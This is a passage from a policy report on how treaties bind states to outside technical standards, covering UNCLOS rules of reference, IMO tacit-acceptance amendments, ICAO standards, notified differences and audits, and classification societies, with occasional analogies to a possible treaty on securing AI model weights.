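Article 94 is in the part of UNCLOS on the high seas, but ITLOS had said in a 2015 advisory opinion that the article applies in all the marine areas the convention regulates, which include the waters around the shoal. The arbitrators found that the collision regulations were already generally accepted at the time of the incidents, and that Article 94(5) therefore incorporated them into UNCLOS. On that reasoning, it did not matter that the Philippines had joined the regulations late.

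The arbitrators then had to decide whether the Chinese ships had broken the regulations, and for this they relied on the report of an independent expert. They found that the ships had approached Philippine vessels at high speed and tried to cross close ahead of them. This breached six rules:

- Rule 2, on the general duty to take the precautions of good seamanship
- Rule 6, on safe speed
- Rule 7, on judging whether there is a risk of collision
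- Rule 8, on action to avoid a collision
- Rule 15, on which vessel must keep out of the way when two are crossing
- Rule 16, on the duty of that vessel to keep well clear in good time

The award is the best evidence that a rule of reference can decide a case, but it does not settle which test of general acceptance to use. The collision regulations were in force, covered nearly all the world's shipping tonnage and had roots in custom, so they would have passed almost any of the tests.

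The award also held China to a standard it had already accepted. China had been a party to the regulations for over three decades, and the state that brought the complaint had joined later. By the same reasoning, a state that had never joined the regulations could have lost too, if Article 94(5) brings them into UNCLOS for all its parties. No tribunal seems to have decided such a case.

Nobody argued the opposite view before the arbitrators. China appointed no agent, and *The South China Sea Arbitration*, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's case summary, quotes China's position that it did "not accept the arbitration initiated by the Philippines". The Philippine team included Oxman and Alan Boyle, another scholar who had written on these clauses. An UNCLOS tribunal must satisfy itself that a claim is well founded even when one side stays away, but its reading would carry more weight if a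 well-prepared opponent had challenged it.

### Agreeing in advance

Sohn's idea that a state consents indirectly by joining UNCLOS would explain how the convention can bind the state to a text it has declined to sign. When a new standard becomes generally accepted, the state's practical duties change, but they still come from the treaty it joined.

One objection is that such general consent means little, since a government that ratified UNCLOS in the 1990s could not have known about the ship efficiency rules of 2011. In the ITLOS climate proceedings, India similarly warned that interpretation would expand the parties' duties on marine pollution beyond what they had consented to. India was objecting to a method of interpretation, but its complaint also applies to rules of reference.

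Sohn's argument is easier to accept because states agreed to follow only standards that fall within each clause's particular subject and that other states widely accept. The outside text must arguably also be technical. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the drafters turned to outside standards because these could be both adaptable and precise. He therefore doubts that the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement are "standards" in this sense. ITLOS included both under the weak "taking into account" clauses, but his point seems sound for clauses with stronger verbs, because a state can hardly "conform to" a broad political commitment in the way it conforms to a rule on safe speed.

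If indirect consent works, a state cannot escape a standard by persistently objecting to it. Persistent objection is a defence against custom, and here the duty comes from a treaty. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho considers this settled. A party to UNCLOS may oppose a standard at the IMO, refuse to join the instrument that contains it and protest for years, but it will still have to meet the standard under Article 94(5) or 211(2) once enough other states have accepted it. Its opposition can make a difference before then. On Sohn's test, opposition from a few states with a special interest could prevent general acceptance. Once the standard is generally accepted, the only complete way out is to withdraw from UNCLOS, which takes a year's notice and means losing the convention's other benefits.

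### States outside UNCLOS

Indirect consent does not apply to states that never joined UNCLOS, most prominently the United States. An outside standard can bind such a state if the state has joined the instrument that contains it, or if the standard has itself become customary law. Otherwise, the standard binds the state only if the UNCLOS clause is customary law, so that all states must follow generally accepted standards, whatever treaties they have signed. Sohn believed that all states have this duty, because in his view the conference that negotiated UNCLOS had also produced new customary law.

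The evidence for this is strongest for collisions, where Harrison says the clause reflected existing custom. It is weaker for the construction and crewing of ships, which the Commission added to its draft later and for a different reason. Article 211(2) was new when states negotiated UNCLOS, so it could have become custom only through those negotiations or afterwards. Harrison argues that the negotiations influenced custom so heavily that one can now speak of a universal law of the sea. The General Assembly's calls on all states to implement particular shipping instruments give that argument some support. But going along with a resolution about one named code does not mean a state has accepted a duty to follow every standard that later becomes generally accepted.

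The United States ratified the 1958 High Seas Convention in 1961, and Article 10 of that treaty requires it to conform to generally accepted standards on safety at sea. The question of custom therefore matters more for its duties on pollution, for which the 1958 convention has no equivalent of Article 211(2).

A state outside UNCLOS, unlike a party, could avoid the clause through persistent objection if the clause binds that state only as custom. The state would need to have objected to the clause itself while the custom was forming. Protesting later against one particular standard would not be enough. Even if the objection succeeded, the state's ships would still face pressure to meet the standards, because foreign ports inspect the ships that call there.

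## How does the International Maritime Organization change binding rules without a new treaty?

The IMO amends the technical parts of its SOLAS and MARPOL conventions by tacit acceptance, which means an amendment binds the parties from a set date unless enough of them object first. The parties usually know more than a year ahead when a new rule will start. A standard that enters UNCLOS through a rule of reference has no clear starting date, because lawyers disagree about when it becomes generally accepted.

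Earlier treaties relied on explicit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect only after enough parties have formally accepted it. Under an older SOLAS clause, reproduced by the legal publisher i-law, an amendment took effect 12 months after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. A government could delay an amendment without opposing it, simply by not submitting its acceptance. Harrison traces the move to tacit acceptance to concern that many amendments were not entering into force. Most of the IMO's regulatory treaties since 1972 have provided for tacit acceptance.

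### Article VIII of SOLAS

i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* gives the text of Article VIII, the amendment clause in the 1974 SOLAS convention. For most of the technical annex, the procedure has five steps:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the IMO's Secretary-General circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee votes. All parties to SOLAS may take part, including any that are not IMO members. Adoption requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least one-third of all parties must be present.
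3. The Secretary-General sends the amendment to every party, which starts a waiting period of two years. A two-thirds majority can choose a different period when it adopts the amendment, but not one shorter than a year.
4. The amendment fails if more than one-third of the parties object during the waiting period. It also fails if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage.
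5. Otherwise the amendment counts as accepted when the period ends. Six months later it enters into force for every party except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objections.

An amendment normally takes at least 18 months after adoption to enter into force. According to Harrison, the parties agreed in 1994 to cut the one-year minimum to six months in exceptional circumstances. A party that accepts a rule but needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year after the rule enters into force.

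The parties kept explicit acceptance for changes to the convention's articles and to Chapter I of the annex, which covers surveys and certificates. These changes need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only those that accept them.

Suppose SOLAS has 150 parties and 120 attend a session. An amendment gets 75 votes in favour and 30 against, with 15 abstentions. The committee adopts it, because 75 is more than two-thirds of the 105 votes cast. Whether the amendment takes effect then depends on who objects during the waiting period.

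| Parties that object | Their share of world tonnage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | In force for the other 120 parties |
| 51 | 3% | Blocked, because 51 is more than one-third of 150 |
| 6 | 52% | Blocked, although 144 parties did not object |

Explicit acceptance would have stopped the amendment even in the first case. The amendment would have needed 100 formal acceptances, and the 75 governments that voted for it could not have supplied them all. Under tacit acceptance, governments that stay silent count as accepting.

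The threshold based on the number of states lets small shipping nations block a rule together, even if they own hardly any ships. The tonnage threshold protects the few states with very large fleets, much as Sohn's test of general acceptance protects states with a special interest. A single party can also opt out by objecting. Aviation has a similar option, in which a state gives notice that its own rules differ.

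Governments have seldom used these powers. Harrison counted fewer than 15 objections to SOLAS and MARPOL amendments up to the end of 2003, and governments later withdrew most of those objections. The procedure has also been fast when governments wanted it to be. After the tanker *Prestige* sank in November 2002, European states proposed a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers under MARPOL, and the new rules were in force by April 2005.

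Tacit acceptance only partly explains this record. The IMO's committees usually negotiate a text until nearly everyone finds it acceptable, so most opposition ends before the waiting period begins. For instance, the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that 125 parties unanimously adopted a set of SOLAS amendments in May 2026, including rules on a new radio system for exchanging data between ships and the shore. Unless enough parties object, the amendments will count as accepted on 1 July 2027 and enter into force on 1 January 2028.

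### How a code becomes mandatory

Much of the technical detail on ship safety is in separate codes. Under SOLAS, a code is mandatory only when a SOLAS regulation names it and requires ships to comply. At its May 2026 session, the committee amended several such codes, including those on life-saving appliances and dangerous goods. It also amended a committee resolution on lifeboat maintenance that a regulation in Chapter III of SOLAS makes mandatory.

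These are dynamic references, but states keep some control over them because changes to a mandatory code also go through Article VIII. An earlier resolution on the life-saving code, published by the UK government (2020), repeats both blocking thresholds in full. A party to SOLAS can therefore object to a revised code before it takes effect. But if the revision becomes generally accepted, Article 94(5) of UNCLOS could still require a state that belongs to both treaties to conform to it.

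Governments can add a new chapter to SOLAS by tacit acceptance, but a new annex to MARPOL binds only the states that expressly consent to it. Harrison quotes the lawyer Louise de La Fayette, who thought this "almost insurmountable barrier to early entry into force" was one reason states put the rules on harmful hull coatings in a separate convention.

### The ship and port security code

The International Ship and Port Facility Security Code (ISPS Code) guards against deliberate attackers rather than accidents, so it resembles a standard for protecting model weights more closely than most shipping rules do. Governments drew it up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The insurer Steamship Mutual reports that 108 parties to SOLAS attended the conference that adopted it in December 2002.

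The conference added a new chapter, XI-2, to SOLAS and adopted the code by a separate resolution. According to Likumi.lv's *Adoption of the International Code for the Security of Ships* (2002), a text of that resolution, the new chapter refers to the code and requires ships, companies and port facilities to comply with the relevant requirements of Part A. Part B gives guidelines for meeting those requirements and is not mandatory under SOLAS. The European Parliament (2003) considered a law that would make some of the code's recommendations mandatory within the European Community, which shows that a region can adopt stricter rules for itself based on shared guidance.

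Under the code, shipowners and port operators need security plans and designated security officers. Governments set one of three security levels, for normal, medium and high threats, and ships and terminals must add protective measures when the level rises. The new chapter entered into force on 1 July 2004, less than 19 months after its adoption, which was close to the 18-month minimum. According to Harrison, Finland was the only party to object.

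Meeting the code by that date was harder than agreeing to it. Some weeks before the deadline, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) cited an IMO survey in which only about 9 per cent of 20,722 ships had certified security measures and 5.4 per cent of 5,578 port facilities had approved ones. On the eve of the deadline, Zawya (2004), a business news service, reported that 11,996 of 22,539 ships, or 53.2 per cent, held certificates.

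The IMO gave a higher figure on the day, stating that governments had approved security plans for more than 86 per cent of ships and 69 per cent of port facilities (MarineLink, 2004). Plans are approved before certificates are issued, which explains part of the gap. But 86 per cent is almost exactly the share of ships that had submitted a plan in Zawya's figures (19,377 of 22,539), and submission comes before approval. The share with certificates is probably the more reliable measure, and by that measure nearly half the fleet was late.

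Compliance kept rising after the deadline. By December 2004, 90 per cent of ships had certificates and 89.5 per cent of more than 9,000 declared port facilities had approved plans, according to RSIS (2004), a school of international studies in Singapore. So the fixed date seems to have pushed governments and companies to act, even though many missed it. But these figures only count paperwork, so they don't show how well a guarded terminal would have kept out an intruder. A count of approved security plans at AI developers would have the same weakness.

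### A voluntary code for autonomous ships

The IMO moved quickly on port security because governments felt they faced an emergency. It is taking much longer to regulate ships that sail with few or no people on board. In May 2026, after nearly a decade of discussions and trials, the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code covers cargo ships and has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026. Its topics include navigation, cybersecurity and remote control centres, and it leaves the master responsible for the ship even when the master is ashore.

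The IMO plans to test the voluntary code first and make a revised version mandatory later. Governments will report on their experience, and the IMO will then draft the mandatory version and consider a new SOLAS chapter to make it binding. It expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. The 18 months between those dates are the normal minimum under Article VIII.

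This timetable may slip. According to the committee's report, several delegations called 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group that finished the code ran out of time to design the trial phase, so the committee postponed that task to its December 2026 session. Some delegations also warned that many developing countries lacked the expertise to oversee such ships. A trial lets regulators correct a standard before it binds anyone, but in the meantime SOLAS does not require its parties to apply the code.

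### Certificates, port inspections and audits

The IMO has no inspectors to board ships. Enforcement starts with the flag state, which surveys each ship and certifies that it meets the convention. Private classification societies, which also write many of the detailed construction rules, do much of this work for governments.

Ports provide a second check on whether ships comply. Under SOLAS, inspectors normally accept a valid certificate from another party. If they have clear grounds to believe that the ship does not match its certificate, they can keep it in port until it can sail safely. Harrison notes that this raises no real problem of jurisdiction, because the ship entered the port state's territory voluntarily. The ISPS Code goes further. According to IAPH, the ports' international association, port authorities may demand security information before a ship arrives and can in some cases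 refuse it entry.

Port inspection also limits what a flag state gains by objecting to an amendment. Under Article VIII, parties that accept the amendment do not have to recognise the objector's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A Finnish ship could have faced extra security questions in foreign ports while Finland's objection stood. Parties must, however, recognise the certificates of a state that has only used its one-year exemption.

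Ships from states outside the convention face the same standards in port. A 1978 protocol to SOLAS requires its parties to apply the rules to such ships as far as necessary to ensure that they receive "no more favourable treatment", and MARPOL contains the same requirement. The flag state still has no duties under SOLAS, but its shipowners must meet the standards to trade with ports that apply them. If the flag state joins the protocol later, it joins the protocol as amended, according to the text published by Qanoon, a legal database.

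Businesses can also press one another to comply. Before the July 2004 deadline, the IMO warned in a circular that ships might be unable to call at ports that lacked approved security plans without risking their own security status. A port that ignored the code could therefore lose customers even if its government did nothing.

Member states also face mandatory audits of how they carry out their duties under IMO treaties. An audit can embarrass a government and help it find gaps in its administration, but audits seem to have much less force than port inspections, which can lead to a ship's detention and cost its owner money every day. In 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee received lessons from 11 audits completed between 2022 and 2024 and passed them to a sub-committee for study.

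### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework has tested tacit acceptance on an expensive and politically divisive rule. It would limit the greenhouse gas emissions from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel and require ships that exceed the limits to buy "remedial units". The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries. The drafters placed the framework in a new chapter of MARPOL's existing Annex VI, where tacit acceptance is available, rather than in a new annex.

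In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025) calls the formal vote unusual. Approval only sent the text out to governments. Adoption required a second vote, for which the committee met in October, and a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. The April result would have easily met that threshold, with about 80 per cent in favour, but many governments had abstained and the United States had not attended. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, describes the April support as "less than impressive" in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

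The United States campaigned against the framework over the summer, and at the October session some governments proposed using explicit acceptance instead. MARPOL allows this for amendments to its annexes. The amendment would need formal acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, who together have at least half the world's tonnage.

Changing from tacit to explicit acceptance could have kept the framework from entering into force. Suppose that out of 100 parties, 60 formally accepted it, 10 objected and 30 did nothing. Under tacit acceptance, it would enter into force for the 90 parties that did not object, provided the 10 objectors had less than half the tonnage. Explicit acceptance would require 67 parties to accept, so the framework would not enter into force.

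Explicit acceptance also posed a practical problem with dates. BIMCO explains that the drafters had assumed a tacit acceptance period of 16 months and set the first monitoring year to start on 1 January 2028. With explicit acceptance, the framework might have entered into force much later or not at all, and the starting dates of some requirements could already have passed by then.

The committee voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year and never voted on the choice of procedure. Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell (2025), lawyers at an Australian firm, write that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia asked for the vote, while BIMCO attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia. After adoption, opponents would have needed the support of a third of the parties, or of parties with half the world's tonnage, to block the framework. Because it had not yet been adopted, a 54 per cent majority on a procedural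 motion was enough to stop it before the waiting period could begin.

Even if an opponent had let the framework pass and then objected on its own behalf, its ships would probably still have had to meet the rules in the ports of states that accepted them, because of the ban on more favourable treatment. Opting out does little for a shipping nation if its customers' ports apply the rule. The features that make IMO standards effective therefore also give opponents a strong reason to prevent adoption altogether.

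The year's delay did not produce agreement. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that a working group in November 2026 ended without a text and that several delegations argued that mandatory payments fell outside Annex VI. The IMO's legal division had earlier advised that MARPOL could contain such a scheme if the parties so decided. The committee closed its session on 4 December 2026 without resuming the adjourned meeting or adopting the framework.

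Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties, including the European Union, China and Brazil, still backed the framework. There was no vote, so it is unclear whether they made up two-thirds. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a newspaper report that a senior American official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, implementation and verification.

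Tacit acceptance keeps slow or indifferent governments from delaying a rule, but it does little to overcome governments determined to block one. The ISPS Code was also expensive for ports and shipowners, so cost alone does not explain the difference. The United States pressed for the new rules in 2002 but campaigned against those in 2025. A treaty on AI security could probably use tacit acceptance for routine updates, such as changes to how developers log access to model weights. It would be much less likely to work for a revision that forced developers to rebuild their data centres, especially if the home states of the largest developers opposed it.

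Keeping everyone in the talks has meant weakening the proposal. The committee agreed on a three-page outline as the basis for a new legal text. According to Carbon Brief, the outline starts with a single tier of emissions targets instead of two, leaves the figures open, and would let companies invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The new rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The adjourned session could resume on 15 October 2027, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. Tuvalu's foreign minister has said that the island states are willing to take their case elsewhere, for example to the ICJ.

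## How binding are aviation standards when states may declare that they differ?

A party to SOLAS that dislikes an amendment has to object before the amendment takes effect. In civil aviation, a state can depart from a standard even years after it took effect, provided it tells the other states. The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, set up this arrangement and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, which has 193 member states. How far a standard binds a member is a harder question than how to bind states outside the treaty, because so few states are outside it.

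### How a standard takes effect

Under Article 37, each state undertakes to "collaborate in securing the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in rules where uniformity helps air navigation. States must therefore work towards common rules, but the article does not commit them to following each one. It also requires ICAO to adopt standards on 11 listed subjects, including pilot licensing and airworthiness, and on any other matter of safety, regularity or efficiency that seems appropriate.

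Under Article 54(l), ICAO's governing Council adopts the standards and designates them as annexes to the convention "for convenience", which suggests that the drafters did not want them to be part of the treaty itself. Adoption requires a two-thirds vote of the Council under Article 90. The Council then sends the annex or amendment to all member states, and it becomes effective within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of the states register their disapproval.

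This is a form of tacit acceptance, but it is harder to block than the version in shipping, where objections from just over a third of the parties are enough. The Council recently grew from 36 seats to 40, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026). With every seat filled, 27 states can adopt a standard, and it would take 97 disapprovals to stop it. The enlargement shows why the drafters kept technical rules out of the treaty. States signed the required amendment to the convention in October 2016, but it took effect only when Ecuador deposited the 128th ratification in June 2026 (ICAO, 2026).

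A state that loses the vote can still depart from the standard under Article 38. If it finds compliance "impracticable" or thinks different rules are necessary, it must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not amend its own rules to match has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or say what it plans to do. The Council then informs all the other states of the difference.

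Many differences are mundane. For example, a text published by EU Monitor explains that a new ICAO amendment required specific approval in general aviation for electronic flight bags, the devices that replace paper manuals in the cockpit. EU law had no such requirement, so the member states had to notify a difference.

The annexes also contain recommended practices, which ICAO considers desirable rather than necessary. Article 38 mentions only standards and procedures, so a state may ignore a recommended practice without telling anyone. But ICAO's Assembly of member states has urged states to report these departures too, according to the foreword of an ICAO manual reproduced by GlobalSpec.

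A standard can incorporate a separate document. Annex 18, on dangerous goods, requires states to achieve compliance with ICAO's detailed Technical Instructions, including later amendments. In 1981, when the Council debated the inclusion of later amendments, its technical advisers estimated that about 10 per cent of the instructions changed each year. The United States said it could not guarantee compliance with all of them, because its own law required it to issue regulations first. It notified a difference, and as of January 2007 it was the only state to have done so.

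### No differences over the high seas

States cannot notify differences from the rules on the flight and manoeuvre of aircraft over the high seas, even if they voted against those rules. Under Article 12, the rules there "shall be those established under this Convention". Uniformity is as necessary for these rules as it is for collision rules at sea.

The exception covers only flight rules. A state may still notify a difference on other standards, such as those for training pilots who cross the ocean. Within its own territory, a state must keep its flight rules uniform with ICAO's "to the greatest possible extent", which leaves some room to depart from them.

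### Does a standard bind a state that says nothing?

A state that neither follows a standard nor notifies a difference has clearly breached its duty to notify under Article 38. Lawyers disagree about whether it has also breached a duty to follow the standard.

Those who think the standards are not binding can point to the drafting history. Edward Warner, who presented a committee's report to the Chicago conference in 1944, said that the annexes had no compulsory force and that states remained free to adopt their own regulations. Thomas Buergenthal, later a judge of the ICJ, argued in 1969 that a state has to comply only where it finds this practicable, and that it can always find a practical reason not to.

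Assad Kotaite, a long-serving president of the ICAO Council, took the opposite view in 1995, calling the system "watertight" because a state must either comply or file a difference. ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* still describes each state as "bound" to put the standards into practice or to notify a difference.

Kotaite's reading fits the text better. Article 90 says that annexes "become effective", which would be an odd phrase for advice, and Warner's remark makes sense if he meant that states could free themselves by giving notice. But even on this reading the duty is weak, because a state can end it by giving notice and largely judges its own reasons for doing so. In 2007 the Assembly asked states to explain why they could not comply, which adds some pressure but doesn't change the treaty.

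A few standards may be too important for states to opt out of under Article 38. Annex 17, on security, requires states to keep unauthorised weapons and explosives off international flights. Other governments would be very unlikely to accept a notice that a state had decided to allow them on board. Some lawyers infer that such standards have become customary law and bind every state, even those that have declared a difference. The inference is plausible, but if other states refused to let such flights land, that would show only that they thought the flights dangerous.

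The convention has formal remedies for a breach. The Council must report infractions to the member states, and to the Assembly if the offending state fails to act within a reasonable time. Under Article 84, a state can bring a dispute about the convention or its annexes to the Council, with an appeal to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state found in default under the disputes chapter loses its vote in ICAO. But a government would have to bring a case first, and it can usually act faster by restricting the other state's aircraft.

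### Why opting out is costly

Article 33 requires states to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences, but only if the requirements for issuing them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. Notifying a difference does not remove this condition. Under Articles 39 and 40, a pilot who falls short of a standard must carry a licence that lists the shortfall, and may fly internationally only with permission from each state they enter.

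Suppose, for illustration, that an annex requires 200 flying hours for a certain licence.

| National rule | Position under Article 38 | Licences abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 250 hours, notified | No breach | Other states must recognise them |
| 200 hours | No breach, and nothing to notify | Other states must recognise them |
| 150 hours, notified | No breach | Other states may refuse them |
| 150 hours, not notified | Breach | Other states may refuse them, if they find out |

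The standard is therefore a minimum for a state that wants others to recognise its licences. It also limits what a stricter state can demand of others, much as shipping standards limit coastal states. If the standard is 200 flight hours, a state that requires 250 must still recognise a foreign licence based on 200.

States can also put pressure on each other through Article 6, which forbids scheduled international flights into a state's territory without its permission. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments oversee their airlines in line with ICAO standards. If a government fails the assessment, its airlines can generally keep their existing services to the United States but cannot add new ones. Mexico's airlines were in this position from May 2021 to September 2023. The European Union goes further and publishes a list of banned airlines, which sometimes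 includes every airline certified by a particular country.

Like port inspections of ships, these measures make the legal right to opt out less useful, and they depend on access to foreign territory. An AI developer can often serve foreign customers without sending anything as visible as an aircraft across a border, so anyone proposing to copy ICAO for AI would need to find something else that other states could withhold.

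### What ICAO's audits measure

ICAO has audited states' oversight of aviation safety since 1999. The auditors examine the government rather than its airlines, checking whether it has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors, a working licensing system and a way of making companies fix problems.

According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the 2022–2024 audits had 790 questions, each marked satisfactory or not satisfactory. A state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of the questions applicable to it that are marked satisfactory. If 700 questions apply and 490 are satisfactory, the state scores 70 per cent.

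The score therefore does not measure how many standards a state follows, still less how safe its flights are. All the questions count equally, so a state with a high score could still have a dangerous gap. ICAO partly addresses this by calculating a separate score for priority questions and by issuing "significant safety concerns" for the worst problems. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns were unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

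Auditors can also mark a state down for not applying ICAO's guidance material or common industry safety practices, where these support the standards. The convention does not require states to follow either, or even to give notice when they differ, so an audit can put pressure on a government to do more than the convention requires.

ICAO (2025) reported to its Assembly that the 187 states audited had an average score of 67.71 per cent at the end of 2024. Omobola (2026) put the latest average at 70.4 per cent in an article on Nigeria's audit results. States do better at writing rules than at enforcing them, averaging 78.3 per cent in 2024 for basic aviation law but only 57.1 per cent for resolving safety problems.

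Some audit scores are nearly two decades old. An ICAO (2026) paper on aerodromes in Asia and the Pacific lists 98.25 per cent for South Korea from a 2008 audit and 80.17 per cent for Brunei from a 2007 audit. The new head of the audit programme told ICAO's *Insight* (2026) that there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results. States also postponed seven safety audit activities in 2025, while ICAO carried out 20.

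Some evidence suggests that audits help. Among states audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, ICAO counted 50 cases in which the score rose, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of about 15. Fatal accidents have also declined since 1999 despite growing traffic, but ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed, so the audits' own effect is unknown.

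States' record on identifying and notifying differences is poor, though it has improved. Nearly every state notifies some differences, and 188 had used ICAO's online system, according to slides from its *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024). But according to the foreword to ICAO's manual, more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences. By the end of 2024 that share had fallen to around 40 per cent. About 80 per cent still had trouble identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the national handbook that pilots and airlines use.

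Kotaite's system may have no gaps in theory, but many states neither comply with a standard nor notify ICAO that they differ. Much of this failure to notify is probably unintentional. An earlier ICAO review found ICAO's guidance unclear about what counted as a difference, and many governments lack staff who can compare their regulations with thousands of provisions. An airline or a foreign regulator therefore cannot assume that a state follows a standard because it has notified no difference.

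### Annex 17 and cyber threats

Annex 17 protects civil aviation against hijacking, sabotage and other deliberate interference. Article 37 does not list security among its subjects, but the annex fits under the article's closing words about other matters of safety. The Council could therefore add a field of regulation without amending the treaty. The annex now covers access to restricted areas, screening of passengers and cargo, responses to attacks, and cyber threats.

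The cyber provisions illustrate the difference between standards and recommended practices. The standard requires states to ensure that operators identify the computer systems and data critical to civil aviation and protect them on the basis of a risk assessment. A recommended practice adds specific measures, such as separating networks, securing the supply chain and limiting remote access. A state that never made its airports assess the risk would have to notify a difference, but a state that let networks stay connected might not have to, provided the risk assessment supported that choice.

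A standard for model weights could likewise combine a firm duty to protect the weights with flexible advice on how to do it, which could change quickly as attackers found new methods. But auditors would have to judge whether the measures were adequate, which is harder than checking a fixed requirement. European governments have already faced this problem. After member states asked for help, the European Civil Aviation Conference's cyber experts endorsed a guide to auditing such measures in April 2026 (ECAC, 2026).

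ICAO began separate security audits in 2002 and has audited 188 states. At the end of 2024, average compliance with the standards in Annex 17 was 70.65 per cent. A second indicator, which measures how well states oversee security, averaged 72.01 per cent. States scored lowest on quality control, averaging 55.6 per cent for the inspections and tests that show whether security works in practice.

The detailed audit findings are more worrying than the averages. In 73 per cent of audited states, the national rules did not accurately reflect all the Annex 17 standards or gave too little guidance for applying them. About 61 per cent lacked a suitable risk assessment method for adjusting their security measures, which is a particular problem for cyber standards that rely on one. And 53 per cent did not hold regular exercises to find weaknesses in their emergency plans. All these states had agreed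 to a system of standards, notices and audits, but many still lacked the basic rules and procedures for carrying it out.

### Sharing results without helping attackers

ICAO publishes each state's safety scores in *Safety Audit Results*, an online tool that lets anyone compare countries. It also names the states with significant safety concerns. Passengers, insurers and journalists can use this information to put pressure on governments.

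Security results need more care, because a list of airports with poor screening would help a hijacker. ICAO publishes the names of the states it has audited, the global averages and the most common failings, but not which states have which weaknesses. At the end of 2024, 11 states had a total of 24 unresolved "significant security concerns", which ICAO posted only on a secure portal. The portal also holds graphs of each state's compliance, and ICAO encrypts its sensitive audit files. The online system for notifying differences, as set up in 2011, also excluded Annex 17, which covers security.

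Disclosing a security concern only to other governments can still have an effect. Between 2022 and 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary security concerns before ICAO posted them on the portal. A government that learns of a serious concern can demand extra screening on flights from the country involved, or stop them. It can do this because it controls access to its own territory, not because of Article 33, which covers aircraft certificates and crew licences rather than airport security.

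The public, however, cannot check whether a particular government is well above or far below the 70.65 per cent average. The same problem would arise with audits of how states supervise the protection of model weights, because thieves could use a published list of weaknesses to choose which developers to target.

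## What happens when the standard comes from a private or industry body?

Governments adopt ICAO's annexes and the IMO's codes, so a state that has to follow them had some chance to influence the text. Some treaties also rely on standards that governments did not write. Article 211(2) of UNCLOS does not cover such standards, but another treaty can include them by naming the kind of body that writes them, as SOLAS does for the structure of ships.

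### Ship construction

Private classification societies, such as the American Bureau of Shipping and Bureau Veritas, inspect ships against technical rules they write themselves. By one estimate, members of their main association class more than 90 per cent of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

Under regulation 3-1 in Chapter II-1 of SOLAS, ships must meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a classification society that the flag state recognises, according to Ship Inspection's *What is the international law on standards of design, construction and maintenance*. The state may instead apply its own national standards if they provide an equivalent level of safety. Guidance from the Swiss Maritime Navigation Office shows that a later regulation takes a similar approach to cranes and other lifting appliances.

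The regulation, as summarised, does not fix an edition of the rules, so it works as a dynamic reference. States have less control over these rules than over the IMO's mandatory codes, because a classification society can revise its rules without going through the SOLAS amendment procedure. A flag state that dislikes a revision can stop recognising the society or write its own standards, but few small states have enough naval architects to write a full set.

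Classification societies write the rules that bind shipowners, but shipowners choose their society and pay its fees. A society that demands thicker steel may therefore lose customers to one that asks for less.

The IMO responded by setting goals and checking the classification societies' rules against them. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted regulation II-1/3-10 in May 2010, and it entered into force on 1 January 2012. According to the IMO's *Goal-based standards*, the regulation covers oil tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long whose owners signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2016.

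The scheme has several layers. The top layer sets the goal that the ship must be safe and environmentally friendly throughout its design life if its operators run and maintain it properly. The next layer contains more specific functional requirements. One sets the design life at no less than 25 years, and another requires enough access to the ship's internal structures for close inspection and measurement of the steel. The societies then write the detailed rules, for example on what counts as adequate access.

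Classification societies that wanted the IMO to verify their rules had to apply by the end of 2013, according to the IMO's *Goal-based ship construction standards (GBS) audit teams will be established*. Experts nominated by member states carried out the audits. The IMO's *MSC.1/Circ.1518* lists the 12 societies that passed and dates the confirmations to 11 May 2016. Secretary-General Kitack Lim said that until then the organisation had had no direct oversight of the societies' structural rules. The IMO treats a ship built under the verified rules as meeting its standard.

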